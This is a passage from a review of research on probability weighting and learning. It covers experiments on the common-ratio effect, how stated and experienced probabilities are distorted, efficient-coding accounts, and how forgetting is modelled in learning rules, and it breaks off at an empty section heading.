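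The majority test is less reliable for groups than for individuals. In a group of 70 of the cautious people and 30 of the risk-neutral ones, 59% will choose the sure $30, but only 45% will choose the safer option after the scaling. The majority changes even though everyone in the group has expected-utility preferences, so some of the 41% could be mixtures of this kind. Even Kahneman and Tversky's result is close to what error could produce. If 80% of people prefer the safer option, and those people all choose at random once the chances are small, 40% of the group will still choose it. The observed 35% is lower, but with 95 people a gap of five points could be luck.

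A test that allows for every such mixture has the opposite fault of missing real violations of expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 groups of 100 choices by someone who follows prospect theory, with random error added. The most permissive criterion, which treats any result that a noisy mixture could produce as consistent with expected utility, detected a violation in 3 groups. The majority test detected violations in 9,727 groups.

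They also offer an explanation for the low count in the 2024 data. They tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a simulated prospect-theory chooser who makes no errors. Only 383 (10.5%) made the chooser switch, and in all 383 the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's average payout. In the rest, one option was too much better than the other for the chooser to switch. An experiment with a wide range of prizes will therefore find few switches even if everyone weights probabilities subproportionally. But the simulated chooser never switched in the opposite direction, so this doesn't account for the 10% of reversals.

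### Separating preference from error in one person

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, avoid the problem of mixtures by studying each person separately. They had 115 students at the University of Zurich make every choice 11 times, for a total of 198 choices per student, and recorded how long each choice took. Every student was inconsistent at least once.

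Counting choices is not enough to establish a preference, because lopsided errors could make a person usually choose the option she likes less. The method therefore also uses response times, since people decide faster when they have a strong preference. For every time limit, it compares how often she chose the safer option within the limit with how often she chose the riskier one. If the safer option's count is at least as high at every limit, and higher at some, then any model in a very wide family that fits her data must give the safer option the higher utility. The family allows any utility function and any distribution of errors that averages zero. If the safer option's count is higher at some limits and lower at others, the test is inconclusive. One student's choices were not counted as a common-ratio switch, even though she chose the riskier option in 6 of 11 trials after the scaling,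 because her response times failed the condition.

The method established a preference in 89% of cases. Among students with an established preference in both halves of a problem, the share preferring the riskier option rose from 9% to 61%, from 12% to 65% and from 14% to 52% in the three common-ratio problems. Shifts of that size are hard to attribute to error. However, the result depends on the link between speed and strength of preference, which has wide support in psychology, and it comes from a small group of students. The example problem, a choice between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21, with both chances then divided by four, is also very close to Kahneman and Tversky's. The result is good evidence that the common-ratio preference exists, but it doesn't show how far the preference extends.

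### A wider range of probabilities

Past experiments cover little ground. A third of the 143 designs use exactly Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, as McGranaghan and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. They therefore tested 20 combinations on 2,102 people. The scaling factor ran from 0.1 to 0.8. The riskier option's chance of winning, as a fraction of the safer option's, ran from 0.3 to 0.9. (This relative chance is 0.8 in Kahneman and Tversky's problems.)

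The experiment also covered Allais's other problem, the common-consequence effect, which the bets on the Dow Jones illustrated. In one of the 20 combinations, people stated the prize H that would make them indifferent in each of three comparisons:

| Safer option | Riskier option | Average H |
|---|---|---|
| $15 for sure | 50% chance of H | $38 |
| 20% chance of $15 | 10% chance of H | $33 |
| $15 for sure | 10% chance of H and 80% chance of $15 | $29 |

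Expected utility requires the same H in all three rows, since each reduces to 0.5u(H) = u(15) when u(0) = 0. The drop from $38 in the first row to $33 in the second shows a common-ratio preference, in which people demand less compensation for risk when the chances of winning are small. The third row differs from the second only by adding an 80% chance of $15 to both options. This lowered H to $29, so it made people less cautious, whereas Allais expected such an addition to make them more cautious.

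Across all 20 combinations, the common-ratio preference grew as the scaling factor fell, and vanished at factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The relative chance had little effect on it. This partly explains the 2024 result, because that experiment used factors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and so missed the region where the preference is strongest. Paired choices in the new experiment, with prizes chosen to make the upward and downward biases from noise roughly cancel, showed the same pattern as the prices.

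The common-consequence effect appeared only when the relative chance was high, and reversed when it was low. The most frequent pattern combined a common-ratio preference with a reversed common-consequence effect, but it made up only 15% of responses. Prospect theory with the 1992 weighting function can't produce this pattern. Even a fitted weighting curve that could take almost any shape described the averages poorly.

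They propose a different model, "upside potential". A person looks at the ordinary expected utility of an option and adds a bonus, which is her total chance of winning anything multiplied by an expected valuation of the winnings. For a single prize x with probability p, this comes to

U = p·u(x) + p²·k(x)

where k is a function that values winnings. Dividing the chances by four divides the first term by 4 and the second by 16, so the second term, which is what makes people cautious, loses importance.

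If u(x) and k(x) both equal x, the score is (p + p²)x. This equals 2x times the made-up weighting function (p + p²)/2, which reproduces both of Kahneman and Tversky's majority choices. In general, though, k has a different shape from u. The effect of probability then changes with the size of the prize, so no single curve w(p) can represent it. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to describe a person's bias with one curvature parameter.

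The authors built the model after seeing the results and call it preliminary. It does not easily explain experiments in which people switch between options with equal average payouts. For example, with u(x) = k(x) = x, it always predicts a preference for the option whose payout is likelier.

### Testing the full property

All 143 designs in the review include a sure amount in the first choice, so a shift in preference could come from either subproportional weighting or a special liking for certainty, which would affect only that first choice. Subproportionality also requires a shift when neither choice includes a sure amount, for example when the chances fall from 50% and 25% to 10% and 5%.

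Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties*, registered a plan to test this for 189 combinations of nine relative chances and 21 scaling factors. The results are in the appendix to Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*. Eight hundred people gave a total of 24,000 prices. Each price is the amount that, at the higher chance, a person considers as good as $30 at the lower chance. Subproportional weighting predicts that this price rises steadily as both chances shrink by the same factor. For the case where the $30 is half as likely as the other amount, the next table compares the average price with the prediction of Prelec's curve, using an exponent of 0.65 and treating value as equal to money.

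| Chances compared | Average price | Prelec's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | $12.74 | $13.64 |
| 50% and 25% | $11.46 | $19.16 |
| 25% and 12.5% | $12.05 | $20.66 |
| 10% and 5% | $12.20 | $21.77 |
| 1% and 0.5% | $14.98 | $23.19 |

The averages have standard errors of 60 to 90 cents. Prelec's curve predicts a jump as soon as certainty disappears, but the average price fell slightly. At the smallest chances, the price had risen by $2.24 overall, compared with the $9.55 the curve predicts. With Kahneman and Tversky's own probabilities, the price rose from $15.86 to $18.19, while the curve predicts a rise from $20.57 to $26.45.

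Farres and colleagues also estimated the trend over all the scaling factors among the 705 people with the most reliable answers. For relative chances from 0.2 to 0.8, moving from a factor of 1 to one near zero raised the price by roughly $1 to $3. At 0.1 and 0.9, they couldn't distinguish the trend from zero. On a second measure, which ranks each person's own answers instead of averaging dollars, the trend at 0.1 is reversed. Part of the weakness may come from the method, because people picked their prices from lists, and some researchers argue that such lists draw answers towards the middle, which would shrink any real difference.

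When asked what prize would make a 1% chance as good as a 0.9% chance of $30, people said $20.46 on average. They would have said nearly $30 if they had felt that one very small chance is about as good as another, which is the intuition behind Prelec's curve.

The evidence for subproportional weighting is therefore strongest in problems similar to the well-known ones, with plainly stated chances, a relative chance of around 0.8, a scaling factor of 0.3 or less, and a sure amount close to the gamble's average payout. There is little sign of it at scaling factors above 0.5, and in the middle of the range it is much weaker than the standard curves imply. An exponent of 0.9 predicts a rise of $3.01 from the top to the bottom of the last table, which is far closer to the observed $2.24 than the prediction from an exponent of 0.65. A modeller who fixes the exponent at 0.65 for everyone will probably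 overstate the bias, and would do better to estimate the exponent from the available choice data.

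## Whether the weighting curve carries over to stated and learned probabilities

The evidence for subproportional weighting comes from people's choices between gambles and the prices they put on them, mostly when the odds are printed. Someone learning a new task has to estimate her odds from experience. If a researcher asks for her chance of success, as Ceren asked the players of his drone game, she reports a probability rather than choosing or pricing a gamble. A model that passes her learned estimate through Prelec's curve to predict her answer assumes that the curve also applies to learned probabilities and to the ones people report.

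### Decision weights are not beliefs

Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that decision weights don't obey the rules of probability and don't measure how strongly a person believes something. They also distinguished overweighting a rare event from overestimating its probability, though a person can do both at once. She can know that a lottery ticket wins one time in a million and still pay too much for it, or she can pay too much because she believes it wins more often.

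Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, combined the two in a model with two stages. A person first judges the probability of an uncertain event A, and then weights that judgement, P(A), as she would weight a stated chance. A bet that pays x if A happens is worth

w(P(A))·v(x)

The model uses prospect theory to describe how people weight probabilities and support theory to describe how they judge them. According to support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so their probabilities for the parts of an event can add up to more than their probability for the whole.

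Suppose eight teams remain in a tournament, and a ticket on each team pays $100 if that team wins. Someone judges each team's chance to be 12.5% and weights it with Prelec's curve, using an exponent of 0.65. If she values money linearly, she will pay $20 per ticket, or $160 for a set that is certain to pay $100. If she overestimates each chance as 25% and applies the same curve, she will pay $29 per ticket, or $232 for the set. We can't tell from her prices alone how much of the excess comes from overestimating the chances and how much from weighting them.

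Under expected utility, a person who doesn't seek risk can't value the separate tickets at more than $100 in total. Fox and Tversky tested this limit, which they call the partition inequality, with bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on economic indicators in a simulated economy. People's valuations violated it, and the results agreed with the two-stage model.

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject would rather bet on their own judgement than on a chance event they consider equally likely, and will even pay a premium to do so. People who don't feel knowledgeable lack this preference. The weight on a judged probability of 60% can therefore depend on where the 60% came from, which the model can't represent with a single function w.

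A stated probability comes from the judging stage. Weighting happens afterwards, so it doesn't alter what the person says. If stated estimates are distorted in a similar way to decision weights, a model of stated judgements needs a separate explanation for that distortion.

### How stated estimates go wrong

They often are distorted. When people estimate how often something happened, they tend to say too much for rare events and too little for common ones, which psychologists call conservatism. In other tasks the answers are too extreme. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, describe both errors with one equation:

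ln[R/(1 − R)] = κ + β·ln[B/(1 − B)] + noise

R is the probability the person reports, and B is the probability an ideal Bayesian observer would report after seeing the same events. In the equation, the log odds of R are a linear function of the log odds of B. A slope β below 1 pulls reports towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 100%. The intercept κ raises or lowers all reports. Suppose κ is zero and the ideal answer is 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. With a slope of 0.5, the odds become 3 to 1 and the person reports 75%. With a slope of 1.5, they become 27 to 1 and the person reports 96%.

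Apart from the noise, this model has the same formula as Gonzalez and Wu's weighting function, with a stated probability in place of a decision weight. Researchers can move easily between the two because they share a formula, but that isn't evidence that they have a common cause.

Khaw and colleagues applied the equation to a task in which 11 people each watched a computer draw 10,000 red and green rings from a hidden box. The participants used a slider to show the chance that a draw would be green. The computer occasionally replaced the box without any signal. The group's median answer was close to the true probability over the entire scale, which suggests that people are good at estimating such probabilities.

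The average slope was 1.03, close to the ideal of 1, but individual slopes ran from 0.41 to 1.82. Of the 11 people, five were reliably conservative, five were reliably too extreme, and only one had a slope that the data couldn't distinguish from 1. With a zero intercept, an ideal answer of 80% becomes 64% for the person with the lowest slope and 93% for the person with the highest. The average was close to 1 because the errors happened to cancel, and 11 people are too few to be confident that they would cancel in another group.

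The estimated slope depends on which draws are included. Participants moved the slider on only 8.8% of draws. When they left it in place, their stated probability did not respond to new evidence, which looks like conservatism. When Khaw and colleagues fitted a single slope to all participants, it was 0.98 over all draws but 1.15 over the draws on which participants moved the slider.

The result can also depend on how a researcher groups the answers. Suppose events have true chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, equally often, and a person's estimates are always 20 percentage points too high or too low, at random. Her estimates are right on average when the researcher groups them by true chance. But when the researcher groups them by stated chance, the events she called 90% likely happen 70% of the time, so she looks overconfident. A curve fitted to stated judgements can therefore only be interpreted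 alongside the procedure that produced it.

### Miscounting as an explanation

Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, explain conservatism without any bias in reasoning. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling a sample of events and counting how many were of the right kind. She sometimes miscounts. Call the chance of a miscount m, and assume it is below one half and the same for both kinds of event. An event then counts as a success in two ways. It was a success and she counted it correctly, which has probability (1 − m)p, or it was a failure and she miscounted it, which has probability m(1 − p). Adding these gives her average estimate:

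average estimate = (1 − 2m)p + m

With m = 0.1, a true chance of 5% becomes 14%, and 90% becomes 82%. Successes and failures are equally likely to be miscounted, but when successes are rare, many more failures are counted as successes than successes as failures.

This straight line is also subproportional. With m = 0.1, chances of 100% and 80% become 0.90 and 0.74, a ratio of 0.82. Chances of 25% and 20% become 0.30 and 0.26, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio moves closer to 1 because the constant m makes up more of the estimate when p is small. So a modeller can't conclude from subproportional judgements that a person weights probabilities as she would in a gamble, because the person may just be miscounting.

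The next table compares the three formulas. The log-odds column uses a slope of 0.65 and an intercept of zero.

| True chance | Prelec's curve, exponent 0.65 | Log-odds, slope 0.65 | Miscounting, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 71% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 87% | 86% |

The differences matter more at 50% than near the ends of the scale, where ordinary noise would hide them. Prelec's one-parameter curve maps 50% to 50% only when its exponent is exactly 1, so it can't represent someone who calls a fair coin 50% likely to land heads but is conservative about everything else.

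Costello and Watts also have a test that doesn't require knowing m. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. In their model, the miscounting terms cancel, so the average should still be zero, and they report that experiments find this. If people's stated probabilities followed Prelec's curve instead, two independent events with a 10% chance each would give 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.07 − 0.25 = 0.04. The difference is small, but it is evidence against applying Prelec's curve to stated probabilities.

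The model can also explain why group estimates are unbiased in tracking tasks like the one with the rings. A person in such a task estimates the current probability and checks whether recent events fit her estimate. To check, she imagines samples that her estimate would produce, but she miscounts those too, which makes them look closer to half and half than they are. Her estimate therefore has to be more extreme to match what she has seen. If 80% of recent rings were green and m is 0.1, the best match is an estimate of (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8, or 87.5%. Miscounting in the estimation itself then pulls 87.5% back to exactly 80%.

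Under the miscounting explanation, each person's errors cancel out, but Khaw and colleagues found large individual errors that cancelled out across people. Miscounting may well contribute to conservatism, but it doesn't explain why half the participants with a clear bias had the opposite bias.

### Rare events and small samples

Learners also lack printed odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev let people learn about gambles by drawing outcomes from them, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Aydogan and Gao (2020) recount in *Experience and rationality under risk* that people in such experiments chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, and that some patterns from described gambles reversed, including the common-ratio effect. The difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience is called the description-experience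 gap. A later meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues confirmed that the gap is substantial.

Early researchers inferred underweighting from choices, such as a majority preference for $1 over a 10% chance of $10. People chose as if they underweighted the 10% chance, but a person might prefer the $1 because of her utility function, or because she never saw the $10 come up.

The second possibility is likely when samples are small. Suppose a person overweights small probabilities in the usual way, following Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65, and values money linearly. If she is told about the 10% chance of $10, she gives it a weight of 0.18, values the gamble at $1.79 and takes it over the $1. If she instead learns by drawing seven times and treats the observed frequency as the truth, she takes the gamble if she sees the $10 at least once and takes the $1 if she never sees it. The chance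 of never seeing it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With six draws the chance is 53%, so a majority of people like her would choose the $1, and a researcher could conclude that they underweight a 10% chance even though their weighting curve hasn't changed.

Averaging across people adds a further error. Aydogan and Gao imagine a group in which everyone draws five times, and half never see the rare outcome while half see it once. Their observed frequencies are 0% and 20%, which average 10%. The curve gives those two frequencies weights of 0 and 0.26, which average 0.13, but it gives 10% a weight of 0.18. Because the curve bends, the group looks less inclined to overweight rare events than any of its members.

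Aydogan and Gao read the literature as showing that sampling error is the main source of the gap. Other factors can also contribute. Recent draws may count for more than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few. A person who draws from a deck and puts each card back also never learns the full list of outcomes. If a deck has paid $3 every time, she can't be sure it always will, so she may not give it the special treatment people give to certainty.

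### Learning the odds exactly

Aydogan and Gao removed sampling error by having students draw all 20 balls from each urn, one at a time and without replacement, so the frequencies they saw were the true probabilities. Another group read a description of the same urns. The analysis covered 88 students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam.

The experiment also separated probability weighting from utility. The students first chose between gambles with the same probabilities, which showed how they valued money regardless of how they weighted probabilities. For each chance from 5% to 95%, Aydogan and Gao then calculated the sure amount that a student should value equally to a gamble if she didn't distort the probability. A student who chose the gamble was overweighting the chance of the better prize, and one who chose the sure amount was underweighting it.

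The students who read descriptions showed the familiar inverse-S pattern. The pattern was weaker, but not reversed, among those who drew the balls. They had no clear bias at 5%, there was some evidence that they underweighted 10%, and they still underweighted 80% and 90%. In Gonzalez and Wu's function, the estimated exponent on the odds was 0.43 with description and 0.61 with drawing. (A value of 1 would mean undistorted sensitivity to the odds.) But the data are also compatible with no difference between the exponents, or even a small one in the other direction.

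The students could take notes, so this was an easy test of memory. d'Acremont, Fornari and Bossaerts (2013), in *Activity in Inferior Parietal and Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, gave people less help. Participants watched 10 to 14 balls come out of a bin, each with a payoff, and then decided whether to buy a gamble on the next ball. The best-fitting weighting exponent was 0.89, but including it didn't improve the model enough to justify the extra parameter. The paper also cites an earlier study of decisions from experience by Hau and colleagues, which found exponents of 0.99 for gains and 0.93 for losses. All three are much closer to 1 than the 0.61 and 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman found with described gambles.

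But the exponent of 0.89 measures distortion of a Bayesian estimate, not of the observed frequency. In the fitted model, people start by treating all payoffs as equally likely and then update, which already draws their estimates towards equal probabilities. If the researchers had applied the curve to raw frequencies, they might have found a lower exponent.

The experiment also gives evidence about which kind of learner to model. Halfway through, the payoffs for the ball colours changed while their probabilities stayed the same. People carried over what they had learned about the colours. A simple delta rule that directly tracked the average payoff predicted their choices worse than every model that tracked probabilities separately from payoffs.

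Aydogan and Gao cite two studies, by teams led by Andreas Glöckner and David Kellen, in which experience made the inverse-S curve more pronounced rather than weaker. Those experiments stayed closer to the original design, in which people remain unsure of the odds, and people generally distinguish less sharply between likelihoods when they don't know them.

Hotaling, Donkin and colleagues (2020) consider the causes of the gap still unsettled, but in *MEM-EX* they show how memory errors could produce apparent overweighting. Their participants saw samples that matched the true probabilities exactly. In one condition, each draw showed its value. In another, people saw only whether the ball was blue (a reward) or red (nothing), and learned the value of blue afterwards. A cumulative prospect theory analysis of the same experiments had found more weight on rare events when people learned the values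 late.

Hotaling and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sometimes attach the wrong outcome to a remembered draw, and do so more often when they learn the values late. Suppose one option paid 10 points in two of ten draws and another paid 6 points in three of ten. If each memory has a 20% chance of being wrong, the average remembered frequencies rise from 20% and 30% to 32% and 38%. The first option's remembered value rises from 2.0 to 3.2 points, while the second's rises only from 1.8 to 2.3. The arithmetic is the same as in Costello and Watts's model of miscounting, but here the errors affect choices. A person's weighting curve can appear to change because of when she learned the values of the outcomes.

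### Efficient coding

If the curve depends on how people take in and remember probabilities, it may also depend on which probabilities they are used to. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, derive this from efficient coding, the neuroscience principle that the brain has limited capacity and represents most precisely what it expects to encounter most often.

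In their model, perceiving a probability p takes three steps.

1. The person has a prior, a set of expectations about which probabilities will come up. F(p) is the share of the prior that lies below p.
2. When she sees p, each of n simple units switches on with probability sin²(πF(p)/2). The number of units that switch on is her internal signal. For large n, this formula makes the signal as informative about p as possible.
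3. She combines the signal with her prior by Bayes' rule and takes the average of the resulting beliefs as her perceived probability.

The prior gives equal weight to a uniform spread over the whole scale and to recent experience. If recent probabilities were between 38% and 62%, F rises steeply over that range. With ten units, the average number switched on goes from 0.9 at 38% to 9.1 at 62%, so she can easily tell the two probabilities apart. If recent probabilities were near the ends of the scale, the average only goes from 4.1 to 5.9, so the two look alike to her and her perceived probability rises less between them.

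Frydman and Jin's April 2025 revision reports an experiment with 532 people in the final analysis. Each person priced a series of gambles, each with a chance of winning $25 that was printed on the screen. The first thirty gambles were practice, with chances from one part of the scale. The next six were a test, with the same chances shown to people who had practised on different parts. The table shows how much a person's price rose for each extra percentage point in the chance of winning. Someone who priced each gamble at its average payout would have added 25 cents per point.

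| Chances in the test | After practice on similar chances | After practice on other chances |
|---|---|---|
| 11–31% | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| 38–62% | 30 cents | 18 cents |
| 69–89% | 25 cents | 22 cents |

The effect is large in the first two rows. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, although it was statistically significant in an earlier experiment by the same researchers with 600 people, which otherwise gave very similar results.

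Halfway through the practice, Frydman and Jin also asked people which probabilities they expected to see next. Their expectations had already shifted towards the probabilities they had been shown. People who gave a higher chance to the range they were later tested on responded more strongly to differences within it. This relationship was clear for low probabilities and weaker for the other two ranges.

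The middle row is awkward for anyone who treats curvature as fixed. If value equals money, the slopes at 50% match those of Prelec curves with exponents of about 0.69 and 1.25. Thirty practice questions were enough to move people from one side of 1 to the other. (Prelec's curve doesn't fit their prices well in any case. Both groups priced a 50% chance at around $8, while the two curves give $11.50 and $13.28. Risk aversion over money could explain low prices like these.)

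### A fixed code with changing expectations

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, agree that people combine a noisy signal with a prior, but they reject the idea that the precision of the signal follows the prior. They derive a formula for the average error that such a person makes. When the noise is small and p isn't too close to 0 or 1, it simplifies to

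average error ≈ d/dp[1/J(p)] + [1/J(p)]·d/dp[ln prior(p)]

J(p) is how precisely the person represents probabilities near p, so 1/J(p) is large where her representation is imprecise. The first term pushes estimates away from values she represents precisely, and the second pulls them towards values she expects.

If she represents probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1, then 1/J(p) peaks in the middle. It rises on the left, so she overestimates small probabilities, and falls on the right, so she underestimates large ones. For example, if the signal is the log odds of p plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and every probability is equally expected, the formula gives an average estimate of 13.6% for a true 10% and 86.4% for a true 90%.

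Tong and colleagues fitted a model that let J take almost any shape to three kinds of data: judgements of the share of coloured dots on a screen, prices for gambles, and choices between gambles. The best fit in each was a U shape, with the most precision near 0 and 1. This is some reason to think stated and choice-based distortions share a source, but it doesn't show that the same person has the same distortion in all three.

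They then ran a dot experiment with 26 people in which the true proportions clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%. People's estimates moved towards the nearer cluster. A model in which precision follows the prior, as in Frydman and Jin's theory, predicts that estimates move away from the nearer cluster. The fitted precision was still U-shaped.

The two experiments conflict. When estimates move towards a common value, they bunch up around it and the curve gets flatter there, but Frydman and Jin found that it got steeper. Their participants read a printed percentage and answered in dollars, while those in the other experiment looked at dots and answered in percentages, and either difference could matter. Tong and colleagues suggest that expectations may adapt quickly and the code more slowly. That would explain the results with dots, but not why thirty questions affected the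 prices so much. For now, a modeller can expect the mix of probabilities to change the curve, but can't reliably predict in which direction.

### How much belongs to the person

The best evidence here for a stable trait comes from the ring-drawing task. Khaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between people's average slopes in the first five sessions and in the last five. Slopes varied about twice as much between people as between one person's sessions. Practice didn't remove the distortions. People with higher slopes also answered faster, which suggests that the slope reflects something about how they approached the task.

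This is modest evidence. The reported p-value of 0.03 for the correlation matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on 11 people gives about 0.06. The amount of random noise in a person's answers was more stable, with a correlation of 0.86. All ten sessions also used the same task with the same mix of probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether a conservative person would stay conservative elsewhere. Khaw and colleagues cite work by Hang Zhang, Xiangjuan Ren and Laurence Maloney in which the same participant's type of bias could change from one task to another.

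A sensible compromise is to give each person their own exponent and let it vary by task. A single exponent for everybody would have fitted the ring task badly, because the average exponent was close to 1 but almost no individual's was. Keeping each person's exponent fixed across tasks would ignore Frydman and Jin's results. A second parameter, for the height of the curve, is also worth including because most people's intercepts in the ring task differed from zero. It is particularly useful for stated judgements, because the only one-parameter Prelec curve that maps a probability of 50% to a stated "50%" is the straight line.

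The fitted curve also depends on which probability the modeller uses as its input. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, a learner never sees it in seven draws, and she says 3%. A model that starts from the true 10% needs an exponent of 1.5 to reproduce her answer, which gives a reversed curve like some of Ceren's fits to the drone game. But her answer may be due entirely to an unlucky sample, with no distortion of probabilities. The modeller can avoid this mistake by starting from the outcomes the learner saw, provided the learning rule correctly describes what she inferred from them.

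## Forgetting in people and in learning rules

Forgetting here means that outcomes a learner has observed lose influence on how she judges her chance of success. Suppose a climber failed on a route five times last spring, has climbed it twice since, and now feels confident. The failures have lost influence on her judgement. The two successes may have displaced them, which could have happened even if she had made all seven attempts in one afternoon. Her memory of the failures may have decayed over the months, which would have happened even without new attempts. Or she may be able to list all five failures if asked, but not have thought of them when she made her judgement. Displacement, decay and failed retrieval can all lead to the same judgement, but modelling each one requires a different learning rule.

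### How new outcomes displace old ones

The delta rule, V ← V + α(r − V), is the same as

V ← (1 − α)V + αr

Each update gives the new outcome a weight of α and multiplies the weight of everything earlier by 1 − α. An outcome that is k updates old has therefore gone through k of these multiplications, and its weight is

α(1 − α)^k

With a learning rate of 0.579, the last four outcomes have weights of 0.58, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.04, starting with the latest. Together they make up 97% of the total weight. A person with this learning rate who fails once after a hundred straight successes will put her chance of success at 42%, compared with 80% if her learning rate were 0.2.

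This recency comes from keeping the learning rate constant. If α is instead 1/n at the nth outcome, the same rule calculates the plain average, in which every outcome has equal weight. (The exact weights also assume that α doesn't depend on the current estimate, which is not true of the nonlinear rule that LaFollette et al. found.)

### Values that fade without new outcomes

The delta rule reduces the weight of old outcomes only when new ones arrive. If a learner keeps a separate estimate for each option, the rule updates only the estimate for the option she has just tried. If her estimate for a route was 0.9 when she stopped taking it ten years ago, it is still 0.9 today.

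To represent decay, a modeller can add a second rule for every option that the learner did not choose:

V ← V + f(D − V)

D is a default value, such as 0.5 for someone with no idea, and f is a decay rate that can differ from α. In the next table, someone tries option A twice and then option B three times. Both estimates start at 0.5, with α = 0.5 and f = 0.2.

| Trial | Option and outcome | A, delta rule only | A, with decay | B, either rule |
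|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, success | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | A, success | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| 3 | B, failure | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| 4 | B, success | 0.875 | 0.740 | 0.625 |
| 5 | B, success | 0.875 | 0.692 | 0.813 |

After the fifth trial, the delta rule predicts that she prefers A, and the rule with decay predicts that she prefers B. Decay towards a default of 0.5 also raises the estimate for an option with a bad record, so the learner will eventually try that option again.

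Ceren's rule for the drone game has a forgetting parameter that works differently. In Ceren (2016), *Learning to Act Optimally in Partially Observable Multiagent Settings*, a factor φ multiplies the old value whenever the rule updates it. Without the terms for spillover and later rewards, the rule is

V ← φV + α(r − φV)

The outcome from k updates ago now has a weight of α[(1 − α)φ]^k, so a φ below 1 makes old outcomes fade faster. It also makes the weights add up to less than 1, which pulls the estimate towards zero. With α = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, a person who always succeeds never rates her chance of success above about 83%. A fitted φ below 1 could therefore reflect pessimism as well as forgetting. Values don't change between updates, so φ doesn't represent decay with time.

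### Forgetting in models of games

Economists have used similar parameters to model people who play a game repeatedly. In the model from *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995), a player has a propensity for each strategy and chooses each with probability proportional to its propensity. A payoff of x adds x to the propensity of the strategy that earned it. As the total of the propensities grows, each new payoff changes these probabilities less, so learning slows.

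The forgetting parameter, again written φ, limits this slowdown by capping the total of the propensities. After every round, the model multiplies all propensities by 1 − φ. With φ = 0.001 and an average payoff of 5, the total stops growing at about 5,000, where each round takes away as much as it adds. From then on, new payoffs keep a small but steady influence. Decay by itself never changes a player's behaviour in this model. A player with propensities of 6 and 4 for two strategies chooses the first 60% of the time, and multiplying both by 0.999 leaves that share unchanged.

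Roth and Erev added the parameter mainly to study the very long run, and some of their simulations lasted a million rounds. The people in their data played only ten rounds each. Over ten rounds, a φ of 0.001 removes about 1% of a propensity, so those data can't show whether people forget. Erev and Roth (1998) used experiments of at least a hundred rounds and found that predictions improved when they added forgetting and experimentation, a tendency to keep trying other strategies.

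Experience-weighted attraction, a model by the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, has two decay parameters. Each strategy has an attraction A, and N measures how much experience the player has accumulated. After each round,

new N = ρ × old N + 1

new A = (φ × old N × old A + payoff) / new N

Here φ is the share the player retains, not the share she loses. For a strategy she didn't choose, the payoff in the formula is δ times what it would have earned.

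If ρ is 0, N is 1 and payoffs accumulate, with older ones discounted by φ. If ρ equals φ, the attraction is a weighted average of past payoffs. N then settles at 1/(1 − φ), and for a chosen strategy the formula becomes the delta rule with a learning rate of 1 − φ. In the early rounds N is smaller, so the player learns faster. If δ is also 0, the attraction of an unchosen strategy shrinks towards zero by the factor φ each round. Displacement and decay then have the same rate, unlike in the rule with f.

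In three sets of experimental data, *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* reports values of φ between about 0.8 and 1, and values of ρ anywhere from 0 to φ. After ten rounds, an old attraction keeps 11% of its weight if φ = 0.8 and all of it if φ = 1. The full model generally fitted better than its special cases, although models of players who form beliefs about their opponents did better in some games.

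### Storing episodes instead of a running estimate

The rules so far keep one or two numbers per option and discard the outcomes. A model can instead store each outcome as a separate episode and assume that people retrieve only some of them.

Suppose someone has succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and estimates her success rate from five that she recalls at random. Her estimates will average 70%, but 13% of the time she will recall only successes. Random forgetting therefore makes her judgements noisy without biasing them. Forgetting produces recency only if she recalls recent episodes more easily. If she recalls a single episode each time, with probabilities equal to the delta rule's weights, her average estimate will match the delta rule's exactly. Researchers can still distinguish episodic recall from the delta rule, because her answers will vary between occasions without any new outcome, and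 a reminder can bring back an old episode.

*Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) models how people would behave in the long run if they recalled only a random subset of their experiences. Such people would choose inconsistently, respond to reminders and underreact to large samples. When the model includes recency and rehearsal, it also explains why errors in forecasts of financial returns are correlated. These theoretical results show that limited memory could produce these patterns, but other mechanisms might too.

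### Recency without loss of memory

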